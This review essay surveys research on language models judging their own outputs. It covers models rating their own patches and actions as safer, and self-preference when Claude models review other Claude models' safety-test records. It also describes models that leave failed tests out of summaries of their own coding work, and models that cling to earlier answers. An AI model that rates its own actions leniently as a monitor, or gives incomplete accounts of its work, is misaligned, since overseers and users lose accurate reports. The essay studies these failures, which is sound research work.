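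The change in the study's ratings resembles the third row, with failing patches gaining more than passing ones when the model rated them as its own. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since a patch that already scores 9 can gain only one point. Whatever the cause, a lenient review can hide the problem from someone who has received bad heating advice, though it does little harm if the advice was good.

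### Which model rated whose patches

The paper is inconsistent about which model did the rating. According to the figure caption, GPT-5 wrote all the patches and rated them for the on-policy results, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them for the off-policy results. In the main text, Khullar and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater for both.

This confusion doesn't affect the fall from 0.99 to 0.89, which is between on-policy ratings, so the same model judged its own patches in every format, whichever model that was. The comparison between on-policy and off-policy ratings is less reliable. The off-policy AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patch was in an assistant turn, but either the model that rated the patches or the model that wrote them must have changed between the two sets of results, which could account for some of the difference. The paper also gives an off-policy figure for the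 same-turn format, although the researchers explain elsewhere that they left such results out because reasoning models can't be made to continue a reply that someone else began. The previous-turn figure is therefore safer to use.

A reader of the summary that Khullar and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong raised another doubt. In a chart of baseline scores, almost every rater seemed to give GPT-5's patches lower marks than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. If the ratings tracked correctness as closely as an AUROC of 0.99 suggests, one would expect the stronger model to score higher. The reader wondered whether the problems were too easy or the ratings carried little information, but did not think either would undermine the main finding, which is about a change in the rating of one patch. Such a change can be real even if the ratings are a poor guide to quality. Still, the doubt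 makes the exact AUROC figures harder to rely on.

### Implied and stated authorship

The previous-turn format only implies authorship by making the patch look like the model's earlier work. Khullar and colleagues compared this format with prompts that state authorship explicitly.

Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. The researchers put the same insecure patches in a user turn and either told the model that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't mention the author. A model's average ratings in these three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Implied authorship lowered a model's risk ratings of its own patches by much more.

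Position alone had little effect on the code ratings either. When the researchers put another model's patch in the assistant turn, the rating usually changed much less than it did for the rater's own patch, and often hardly at all. This helps rule out the possibility that ratings changed only because the baseline prompt sounds stricter than the follow-up question, since a stricter prompt should lower the ratings of all patches by a similar amount.

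Models also gave little special treatment to their own text when it appeared in a user turn. The LessWrong reader who was puzzled by GPT-5's marks had also asked whether models are more lenient with their own work than with others' work, and one of the researchers replied that the baseline scores showed minimal leniency. So in the code tests, the large effect appeared only when the text was the model's own and was in the assistant turn.

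If researchers wrote one heat pump proposal for the heating experiment and inserted it into every model's history as an assistant turn, the wording would stay constant. But the models might not treat the proposal as their own, and the experiment could then miss most of the effect. Khullar and colleagues warn developers about the same problem. A company may choose a cut-off for a reviewing model because it works well on a fixed set of other people's code, then use the model to review code it wrote itself, where it works less well.

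The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do in a code security task and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. In some cases the bias did weaken as the reasoning got longer. They suggest that long reasoning makes the exchange less like one the model would have produced itself, so the weaker bias may not mean that the model thought more carefully about the code.

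Nobody has established why the bias occurs. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an answer acts as a commitment that affects later judgement, and that training models to behave as coherent agents may contribute. They compare the effect to the way people keep investing in a failing plan because they started it, but the comparison doesn't identify a mechanism. One LessWrong reader asked whether the process that led to the answer matters, or only that the answer is in the context. The researchers still found the bias after removing hidden reasoning from the reasoning models' histories, so that reasoning, at least, can't be essential.

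### Risk ratings, essays and simpler questions

In other tasks, models rated the security risk of code or the danger of actions in simulated office software. They generally gave lower risk ratings to actions that appeared to be their own. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when it appeared to be their own. A few ratings dropped from 9 or 10 to 0, and such reversals were five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reports a more typical effect in its abstract. Models rated one risky action as 20% less risky after being forced to take it than when judging it in isolation.

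These results complicate the account based on code, because some ratings in the simulated office tasks changed considerably even for actions the model had not chosen. In some settings, an assistant turn can be enough by itself to change a rating. The researchers left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, or replaced the action with a safer one. A model that disowns an action is hardly being lenient about it, so excluding these cases may make the average effect larger than the one a user would see.

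Advice about a house probably has more in common with an essay than with a patch, and the evidence from essays is weaker. Khullar and colleagues had models rate how harmful identical essays on ethical dilemmas were, with and without an implication that the model had written them. They report that the implication shifted ratings in a model's favour more often than against it. The average shifts they list run from +0.74 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to −2.42 for Gemma 3, with seven of the ten models below zero. If higher numbers mean more bias, as in the caption, most models judged the essays more harshly when the essays appeared to be their own, which conflicts with the reported finding. But the numbers may be changes in the harmfulness rating, in which case negative numbers would mean leniency and the list would match the finding.

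These essays were also off-policy, so one would expect a small effect. On multiple-choice questions, models rated an option higher after selecting it. On open-ended factual questions, the effect was modest and did not appear every time.

Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks and prompts are simple. They did not test conversations with many turns, or conversations in which software has replaced the early turns with a summary, which is common when an agent works for hours. They had few examples of models taking seriously harmful actions without prompting. For the same-turn format, they used patches that models had written without being asked for a rating, so the text was slightly different from what a model would write if it knew a rating was coming. They think this may have reduced the measured effect.

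### Accepting a correction to its own draft

A lenient rating need not lead to a bad decision, because a model shown a specific correction might accept it as readily as any other model would. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using drafts whose faults a computer program could confirm.

The researchers used IFEval, a set of 541 writing tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as "respond in all capital letters" or "include the word X". Models wrote drafts, and some were told to rush so that they would make more mistakes. For each draft that broke an instruction, the researchers generated small edits and kept one that the program confirmed would fix the fault without breaking any other instruction. Two models then decided whether to accept the edit. The model that had written the draft decided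 in the same conversation. The other model decided in a fresh conversation that showed it the task, the same edit and the draft, which was described as "a draft response". Neither was told that a program had approved the edit. Each made the decision three times and gave a one-line reason.

Across 85 drafts, models that had written the draft rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). A positive difference would have meant that models resisted corrections to their own drafts.

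| Author of the draft | Drafts | Author rejects edit | Fresh model rejects edit | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% | −5.1 |

The authors' rates are all close to 15%, while those of the fresh models range from 8.8% to 43.6%. Guey and Bougault conclude that the differences between rows mostly reflect how strict the fresh models happened to be. Because the fresh judge was always a different model, the measured difference combines two things:

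difference = effect of authorship + (author model's usual strictness − fresh model's usual strictness)

If Llama is a lenient editor and the models judging its drafts are strict, the result will be strongly negative even if Llama treats its own drafts the same as other models' drafts. The edits to Llama's drafts may also have been worse than the edits to other drafts. The researchers rotated the models so that each served as both author and fresh judge, but differences in strictness would cancel in the total only if each model did both jobs equally often. GPT-4o-mini wrote 34 of the drafts and Llama wrote 13.

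Guey and Bougault propose having every other model judge each draft, which would average out the strictness of any single judge. Showing the draft to the model that wrote it, in a fresh conversation, would be more direct. The strictness term would then be zero, as it is in Khullar and colleagues' main comparison.

The study is also small. Guey and Bougault warn that they can't exclude effects below about 13 points, and so describe self-preference here as "weak or absent". But the interval allows for models that wrote the draft being up to 13 points more willing than fresh models to accept a correction, and only about 3 points less willing. That would be fairly good evidence against strong resistance if strictness were not a problem. In an earlier pilot with two models and 27 drafts, authors and fresh models both accepted 84% of the edits. The pilot also gave a slight hint that authors were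 harder on themselves, but this disappeared in the larger test.

The authors' reasons are a rare example of written objections in this research. In 38 of their 39 rejections, the authors pointed to a flaw in the edit, and in the other they said only that they preferred the original. In one case the edit added a required name but spoiled the rhyme scheme of a limerick. That objection seems fair, because the program checks only the listed instructions, so an edit can pass and still make the text worse.

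The 38 is weak evidence, however. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models under test, sorted the reasons into categories. Guey and Bougault don't report the same breakdown for the fresh models, which may have pointed to flaws just as often. And a model defending its draft would probably look for something wrong with the edit rather than write "I prefer mine", and its reason would then count as finding a flaw.

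### Scoring a draft and accepting a fix

The two studies gave the models different tasks, which may be why they seem to disagree. A model rating its own patch has to find any faults itself. In the editing study, someone has already found the fault and written the correction, so the model only has to recognise an improvement. If the heat pump needed larger radiators, for example, a model that never considered them might give its recommendation an overly lenient 9 out of 10, and still reasonably agree at once when the user suggests adding them to the plan.

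Accepting an edit, such as adding a missing word, also leaves the rest of the model's original answer unchanged, whereas a low rating is a judgment against the whole answer. A correction to the heating plan might be more like the edit, and a suggestion to replace the heat pump with a boiler might be more like the low rating. Guey and Bougault tested only small edits, and they note that larger questions of style, argument or factual accuracy could produce a different result.

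In the conversation where the model wrote the draft, the edit arrives in a user message directly after it. A model that tends to agree with users might accept the edit for that reason, which could hide some attachment to the draft. The fresh model also receives the edit from a user, but that user isn't contradicting anything the model has said.

The studies also measure different outcomes, and a decision to accept or reject can stay the same while a rating moves by two points. The editing study also used less capable models, because the best models make too few mistakes on IFEval. Testing whether the task itself explains the difference would require giving the same models both tasks. They could rate a faulty draft of their own in the original conversation and in a fresh one, and then receive the correction in each.

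### Telling a model that Claude wrote it

Anthropic has tested how several of its models judge outputs when told who wrote them. It uses Claude models to review records of what other Claude models did in safety tests, and a reviewer might be too lenient toward a model it identifies as itself or a closely related one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, one of the reports Anthropic publishes with new models, describes a test for this.

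The reviewing model reads records of an AI agent at work and scores the agent's behaviour from 0 to 10. In some records the agent does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user. The prompt attributes the record to Claude in one condition and to a leading model from another company in the other. A smaller Claude model, different from all the reviewers, produced every record. Anthropic did this so that reviewers could not recognise their own work and only the label could change the scores between conditions. The test has four variants, depending on whether the reviewer is told that it is Claude and whether it can reason before scoring.

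| Reviewing model | Extra points for records labelled as Claude's |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when reminded that it is Claude |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four variants |
| Mythos Preview (an earlier version) | Less than 0.1, not significant |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Small but significant, at most 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None measurable in any variant |
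| Claude Mythos 5 | None significant |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes the four variants and reports the results for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The Mythos 5 result comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic announced their successors in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

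These small numbers are consistent with the code study, where Khullar and colleagues also found that stated authorship typically moved ratings by less than half a point. They found large effects when a model judged text that it had produced and that appeared in its own turn. Anthropic's test deliberately excludes text the model produced, and it uses a sentence about who wrote the record instead of placing the record in the model's turn. A model could therefore score zero on this test and still be lenient when a user asks it to rate the answer it has just given.

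Chae and colleagues found that labels did change scores for stories and research proposals, but whether a model rates its own previous turn too leniently is a separate question. Anthropic's test is a reasonable check for its intended use, where one Claude model reviews another's work in a separate context, but it would miss any favouritism that depends on recognising a familiar style.

Another test in the Opus 4.8 report comes closer to implying that the model is judging its own work. Anthropic gave models the history of a coding job that had gone partly wrong, written as though the model had done the work. For example, some tests had failed or a requested feature was missing. A user then asked for a summary, sometimes adding that the model seemed to have done a great job. Mythos Preview failed to mention the important problems in 27.6% of cases, and Opus 4.8 in 3.7%.

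This test examines what a model tells the user, which a rating can't show. A user who asks about a heat pump may care more about whether the answer mentions the radiators than whether the model scores it 7 or 8. However, the history was off-policy, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the models may not have treated the work as their own. The user also asked for a summary, not criticism. The test had no condition in which a model summarised the same flawed job presented as someone else's work, so the 27.6% could reflect leniency towards its own work or a habit of leaving problems out of any summary.

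## Keeping an earlier choice when it is visible

Suppose a model recommends a heat pump, and the user returns with a second opinion from another model, which is right about 70% of the time on questions like this one and recommends a gas boiler. The first model must then keep or change its recommendation, with its earlier answer visible in the context. Choice-supportive bias would make it keep the heat pump more often than if that answer were missing. Kumaran and colleagues measured how often models switch with and without the earlier answer, and tried to find out what causes the difference.

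### Choice and commitment in people

The idea comes from research on people. In one experiment that Kumaran and colleagues describe, participants watched a field of moving dots and chose between two options for the direction of movement. They then estimated the exact direction, and their estimates were strongly biased towards the option they had just chosen. Other studies found that after people choose between two attractive things, they value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, so a difficult choice later seems easier than it was.

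People may keep an earlier choice for several reasons. Treating it as settled saves the effort of continuing to weigh every possibility. Someone who remembers choosing an option, but not why, may also infer that there was a good reason. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance focuses more on the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's behaviour. In Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of smokers who know the risks. Instead of stopping, they may question the evidence or think of a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes.

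Researchers can delete a language model's earlier answer from the context to measure what the model would choose without it. This is hard to measure in people, because nobody can make them forget an answer they gave a minute ago.

### The same question with the first answer shown or hidden

Kumaran and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. A typical question was "What is the latitude of Ban Pa Sak? a) 16.8 b) 25.3". They read the model's confidence from the scores it gave to "a" and "b" as the next token, using the formula

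confidence in option *i* = exp(*x*ᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(*x*ⱼ / τ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the raw score for option *i*, and the sum runs over both options. Dividing by τ corrects for raw scores that would give more confidence than the model's accuracy justifies. The researchers set τ to 3.3, the value at which confidence best matched accuracy on 40,000 other questions. For example, if "b" scores 3.3 points more than "a", the uncorrected formula (τ = 1) gives 96% confidence in "b", and the corrected one gives 73%.

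A second message then described another model, trained on the same data and with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could choose its accuracy and its answer, which agreed with Gemma's first answer, contradicted it, or was blanked out. Gemma's first answer was either visible in its earlier turn or replaced by "xx". The researchers tested each of 2,000 questions with all 36 combinations of accuracy, advice and visibility.

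Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Under opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the adviser's answer was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer but changed a hidden one in roughly 12% of cases, judging by the overall averages.

Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer, even without advice. When the answer was hidden, Gemma's average confidence in it was almost the same at the end as at the start (a difference of 0.001). When the answer was visible, average confidence was 0.21 higher at the end. The visible answer provided no new evidence about the city, since Gemma's initial confidence already reflected the information it had.

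Three other models showed the same bias, though not to the same extent.

| Model | Changed answer under opposing advice, first answer hidden | Same, first answer visible | Added confidence from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | +0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | +0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | +0.14 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available |

When the advice opposed GPT-4o's earlier answer, making that answer visible hardly reduced how often the model switched. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o reacted so strongly to contradiction that the visible answer could make little difference. The bias was clear without advice, when GPT-4o changed 35.2% of hidden answers and only 0.7% of visible ones. OpenAI did not give access to o1-preview's scores, so Kumaran and colleagues could measure only that model's switching. A fifth model, DeepSeek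 7B, switched more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%). It evidently could not use the advice, and they did not analyze it further.

All of these models are old by now. *Silent Dissent* (2026) includes a similar comparison with Qwen3.5-4B, a small but more recent model. An agent answers a question and then faces a majority that disagrees. The agent gave in on 8% of questions when its earlier answer was visible and on 89% when it was hidden. Two of the other three models also gave in less often when their answer was visible, but Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden. The comparison was exploratory, but it is a good reason not to assume that showing a model its earlier answer always makes it more likely to keep that answer.

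### Three simpler explanations

A model might switch less often when its earlier answer is visible, for reasons that have little to do with commitment. Kumaran and colleagues tested three of these reasons on Gemma 3 12B.

To test whether Gemma was just copying the earlier letter without rereading the question, the researchers asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes, and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all types of advice, Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was reading the question as well as the earlier answer. A model could still fall back on the earlier letter when it is unsure, as Gemma may have been on the city questions, which the researchers had deliberately made hard enough for it to get about a quarter of them wrong.

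The model might also keep its first answer because text in the context outweighs knowledge stored during training. That answer is written in the conversation, whereas the model has to recall the latitude of a city such as Ban Pa Sak. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence and the earlier answer were both in the context. Gemma got 76% of these questions right, about the same as for real cities. It changed 17.2% of visible answers and 33.2% of hidden ones, a gap of 16 points compared with 19.4 for real cities. According to the main text, the bias was not significantly different from the original one, but according to a figure caption it was significantly lower. Most of the bias remained either way, so this explanation can account for a small part of it at best.

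The third possibility is anchoring, which should not depend on who gave the earlier answer. To test this, the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared, with Gemma changing 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, a difference that was not significant. In the example prompt, only the user's second message changes, so the letter itself seems to have stayed where it was.

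Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive to be consistent with one's own answers. Their best evidence is the last control, which changed the author's name but also added that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt included no such statement about Gemma. A model might reasonably give less weight to an answer of unknown quality. Telling Gemma in both versions that the accuracy was unknown would remove this difference.

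Even so, Gemma's behaviour is hard to defend as good reasoning. A second opinion from a model of similar size deserves some weight, because that model might have learned something Gemma has not. Seeing its own answer again is no reason for Gemma to give that answer extra weight. In these experiments, Gemma gave considerable weight to its own answer and almost none to the supposed second opinion.

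### Why one sentence about authorship can matter

In the code tests by Khullar and colleagues, telling a model that it had written a patch typically moved its ratings by less than half a point. In the city experiment, one message crediting the answer to another model removed the effect entirely. There are two possible reasons why these findings are compatible.

One is that the patch was in a user turn, whereas Gemma's answer was apparently in an assistant turn. A sentence might cancel the impression that an assistant turn creates even if it can't create that impression by itself.

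The other concerns how much there is to judge. A model can read a patch and look for errors in the code, whoever wrote it. The letter "b" contains no such evidence, so an earlier "b" can influence the model only through where it came from.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, offer some evidence for the second explanation. They asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, then presented each dilemma again with an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. This answer was always a number the model had not favoured, so it was false to call it the model's own. Even so, the models were generally influenced more by positions presented as their own. Simply telling a model that it gave an answer can therefore increase that answer's influence, at least when the model is shown only a number and the question has no correct answer.

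If this is right, how the user asks about the old house will matter. When the user asks for the weaknesses of a detailed heat pump proposal, the model has plenty to examine, so saying who wrote the proposal may make little difference to its answer. The city experiment is more like asking "so, heat pump or boiler?" after a one-word recommendation.

### The effect of a yes or no on the next question

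An earlier answer can also affect answers to other questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open-weight models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?". The first answer was planted in the model's own turn, as "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other, and the two conversations were otherwise identical. The measure is

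coupling = log-odds of Yes after a first Yes − log-odds of Yes after a first No

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of Yes to the probability of No. In a made-up example, a model says chess is physically demanding with probability 70% after a first answer of Yes and 50% after a first answer of No, so the coupling is 0.85 − 0 = 0.85. A negative coupling would mean that the model was less likely to say Yes after a Yes than after a No.

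Armstrong then compared each model's internal state just after "Yes" with its state just after "No". The difference pointed in a similar direction for many questions. Removing that shared direction left at most 17% of the coupling in every model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the models trained to follow instructions. The earlier answer thus affects later ones largely through one fairly simple internal signal.

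The evidence does not yet show that this signal causes choice-supportive bias. Armstrong's measure compares a planted Yes with a planted No, so it shows the effect of which answer is in the model's turn, not of whose answer it is. It is also reasonable for an earlier answer to have some effect on a later one. Someone who has just agreed that chess is a sport probably should be a little readier to call it physically demanding.

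### Too much weight on disagreement

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma was biased towards its first answer when that answer was visible. When the answer was hidden, Gemma made the opposite error and lost far too much confidence if the adviser disagreed.

They judged this against Bayes' rule, which gives the correct confidence after new evidence. Let *p* be the model's confidence in its first answer and *a* the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser picks the other option, then

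new confidence = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

The first term, *p*(1 − *a*), is the probability that the model was right and the adviser is wrong, and the other term is the probability of the reverse. If they disagree about a question with two options, one of these cases must hold.

Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is 70% accurate disagrees. The probability that the model is right and the adviser is wrong is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the probability that the model is wrong and the adviser is right is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. The model's new confidence is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, so it should be less sure than before but keep its answer.

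On average, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. The correct drop in this example is 0.17, so Gemma's drop would be about 0.43. Its confidence would then be roughly 0.37, below one half, and it would switch to the option it should consider less likely.

This illustration applies an average ratio to a single case, but the true ratio must vary with the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser is always right, the correct confidence is zero, so overreaction is impossible. If the adviser is right half the time, the correct change is zero, so there is no ratio to calculate.

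The observed switching supports the same conclusion as the example. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the first answer falls below one half only if the model's initial confidence, *p*, is lower than the adviser's reliability, *a*, so the model should switch only in that case. Kumaran and colleagues report the confidence at which Gemma, with its answer hidden, switched half the time. Gemma usually switched below that level and usually kept its answer above it.

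| Accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence below which switching is correct | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where the advice was right half the time. On a two-option question, that is no better than a coin toss, and the prompt stated that 50% was random chance. Gemma still usually abandoned answers in which its confidence was as high as 0.75.

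When the adviser supported the first answer, Gemma's confidence rose by close to the correct amount, with an average ratio of 1.095. For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy agrees, its confidence should rise to 90%, and Gemma's average ratio would take it to 91%. The researchers argue that a general eagerness to go along with others doesn't explain this asymmetry, because it should make the model overreact to support as well as opposition. They mention training on human feedback as a possible cause of the excessive deference, but did not test it. The advice was presented as coming from another model, and a user's objection in an ordinary conversation may have a different effect.

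Larger or more capable models did not do better. The ratio for opposing advice was 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o.

When the first answer is visible, the two errors push confidence in opposite directions. After subtracting the confidence that Gemma gained from seeing its answer, the researchers found that disagreement still lowered its confidence by about 2.0 times the correct amount. In the example, disagreement lowers confidence by 0.34, while the visible answer raises it by about 0.21. The final confidence is 0.67, close to the correct 0.63, and the model keeps its answer.

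The averages show the same offset. When advice opposed its answer, Gemma's confidence was 0.30 too low when that answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. Hiding a model's earlier choice therefore removes one bias but may expose another. The offset was much weaker for GPT-4o, whose confidence was still 0.25 too low when its answer was visible.

### Money for a failing division

People sometimes put more resources into a choice after it has gone wrong. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and economists call a similar tendency the sunk-cost fallacy. Researchers have used escalation to explain overruns on large projects such as the Sydney Opera House and Denver's airport. In the classic experiment from the 1970s, participants invested a company's money in one of two divisions, learned how it had done, and then invested again. They were most inclined to keep backing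 a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) repeated this experiment with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one version, o4-mini received ten years of financial results and gave $10 million to one of the two divisions. It then received the results for the next five years and divided another $20 million between the divisions. In the other version, a predecessor had made the first investment. The researchers ran each combination of chooser and outcome 500 times.

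| Who made the first investment | Average for that division after poor results | Average for that division after good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

An equal split would have given each division $10 million. The model cut funding for failing divisions sharply in both versions, and it gave about half a million dollars less to a division it had chosen itself than to one it had not. People in the original experiment gave more to a division they had chosen themselves.

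The small difference between $4.65 million and $5.18 million may have little to do with responsibility. When o4-mini had made the first choice, the prompt said that senior management was watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement. That warning, which was missing from the predecessor version, could by itself make a model more careful with a losing division. The predecessor's division was also chosen at random, whereas o4-mini picked its own from the financial data, so the two groups may have judged different divisions. The experiment is better evidence that o4-mini did not escalate than that responsibility made it commit less.

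This result need not conflict with Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer, because the situations differ. Gemma's confidence rose when it received no new information, whereas five years of poor results are clear evidence against the first investment. In the city experiment too, models responded strongly to evidence against their answer. In the old house example, the closer comparison depends on what the user brings back. A quote that doubles the price of the heat pump resembles the poor results, while "Are you sure?" is more like Gemma's case because it adds no information about the house.

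Barkett and colleagues also report a large reversal in a role-play with a personal stake. The prompt cast o4-mini as a finance executive who had championed one division for more than 20 years and whose stock options depended on it. The division was now in decline, and the executive was getting divorced and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

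This is weaker evidence of commitment, because o4-mini never made the first choice. It read a description of a person with strong motives to favour one division and was asked to decide as that person. Sending money there could be an accurate portrayal of the character, or a sensible decision for someone whose savings depend on that division. The researchers compared the 69% with an equal split. They had no comparison group that saw the same two divisions without the personal details, so we don't know how much o4-mini would have given the division otherwise.

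In another of their experiments, two copies of the model discussed an investment. The copies backed the failing division in 99.2% of cases when they were equals and in 46.2% when one was in charge. These figures need checking, because the average shares reported for one division, 0.462 and 0.992 in two groups of almost the same size, cannot produce the reported overall average of 0.487.

An older and broader test also found little escalation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using pairs of management decisions that differed in one detail. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment and 0.60 for anchoring. The models answered each item in a separate request, so any earlier decision came from the written scenario rather than from a choice the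 model had just made. On average, the 20 models strongly preferred change to the status quo, the opposite of the usual human bias.

### Essays written by choice

Another way to test commitment is the "induced compliance" procedure from dissonance research. An experimenter gently persuades people to argue for a view they don't hold, then measures whether their own view has moved. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted the procedure for GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its later evaluation of him shifted toward the position it had argued. Lehr and colleagues report that the shifts were significantly larger than those usually found in people.

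The shift alone is not strong evidence of commitment, since the arguments in a favourable essay might lead a model that reads them to give a more favourable evaluation, whoever wrote them. But the shift was much larger when the prompt made it seem that GPT-4o could choose which essay to write. This result is more informative because the arguments can't explain the difference if the chosen and assigned essays were equally persuasive. The researchers describe the result as a functional analogue of human selfhood, but leave open how closely the process resembles attitude change in people.

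Apparent choice also mattered when Zhuang and colleagues had models pick one of two candidates and then explain the traits of both. The models' bias towards the chosen candidate grew when they were given apparent control. Larger models may be less prone to this bias, and some models did better on similar tasks than a group of 284 well-educated people.

The sense of having chosen freely would be easy to vary in the heating example. One user could ask the model which system it would pick, and another could ask it to make the best case for a heat pump. The model might give much the same arguments in both conversations, but it would have made a choice only in the first. If it later criticised the heat pump more gently in that conversation, the arguments alone could not explain the difference.

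## Missing errors in its own text

Suppose a language model adds up the heat loss of each room in an old house, gets the sum wrong, and recommends a heat pump that is too small. It may leave the mistake in place because it lacks the knowledge to spot it, or because it doesn't check. If it would have corrected the same sum in a user's message, lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

### One error in two roles

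Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, a paper since revised, makes this comparison by planting errors. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. In one version, the user asks the question and the model's own turn begins with "The answer is 3", which the model can then continue. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. The words are identical, and only the markers showing who is speaking change. Another model then checks whether the reply reaches the right answer. The measure is

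blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reaches the right answer 28% of the time when the error is in its own turn and 80% of the time when the same error is in the user's turn. The blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65, so the model misses 65% of the corrections it is able to make. A score of 0 would mean the model does equally well in both cases.

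The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems in which GPT-4.1 inserted a faulty step, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models made themselves. Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Their blind spot averaged 64.5%. Four of them had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic and object-tracking puzzles.

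Outsiders cannot write the start of most commercial models' replies, but they could for two Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4%.

| Claude Sonnet 4 | Corrected in its own turn | Corrected in the user's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 42.7% | 99.7% | 57.2% |
| School mathematics | 65.5% | 97.4% | 32.8% |
| Harder mathematics | 57.6% | 87.7% | 34.4% |

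Sonnet 4 missed the most errors in its own turn on the easiest questions. "The answer is 3" looks like a complete reply, so the model may stop there, whereas a user who sends a wrong answer is waiting for a response. The two versions therefore differ both in who seems to have made the error and in what the model has left to do. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these differences, and makes claims only about conversational role, not authorship.

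Neither of the benchmark's two versions covers a user who asks, "What is wrong with your recommendation?" In that case, the error is in an earlier model turn, and the user has explicitly asked the model to look for it.

The blind spot is also a relative measure, so it can be large even when a model corrects few errors in either turn. On the harder mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 2.0% of errors in its own turn and 18.1% in the user's, a blind spot of 89%. If it had corrected errors in its own turn as often as those in the user's, more than four-fifths would still have gone uncorrected.

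### "Wait" and the training data

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. On school mathematics, the models' average accuracy with the error in their own turn rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, not far below the 88.1% they achieved when the error was in the user's turn. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct many of these errors once prompted. Every planted text contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

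Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write or rate example replies tend to favour polished ones, so few examples contain an error followed by its correction. In five ordinary collections of training examples, the median example contained no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". In two collections generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Part of that difference is probably due to length, since reasoning models write far more per example.

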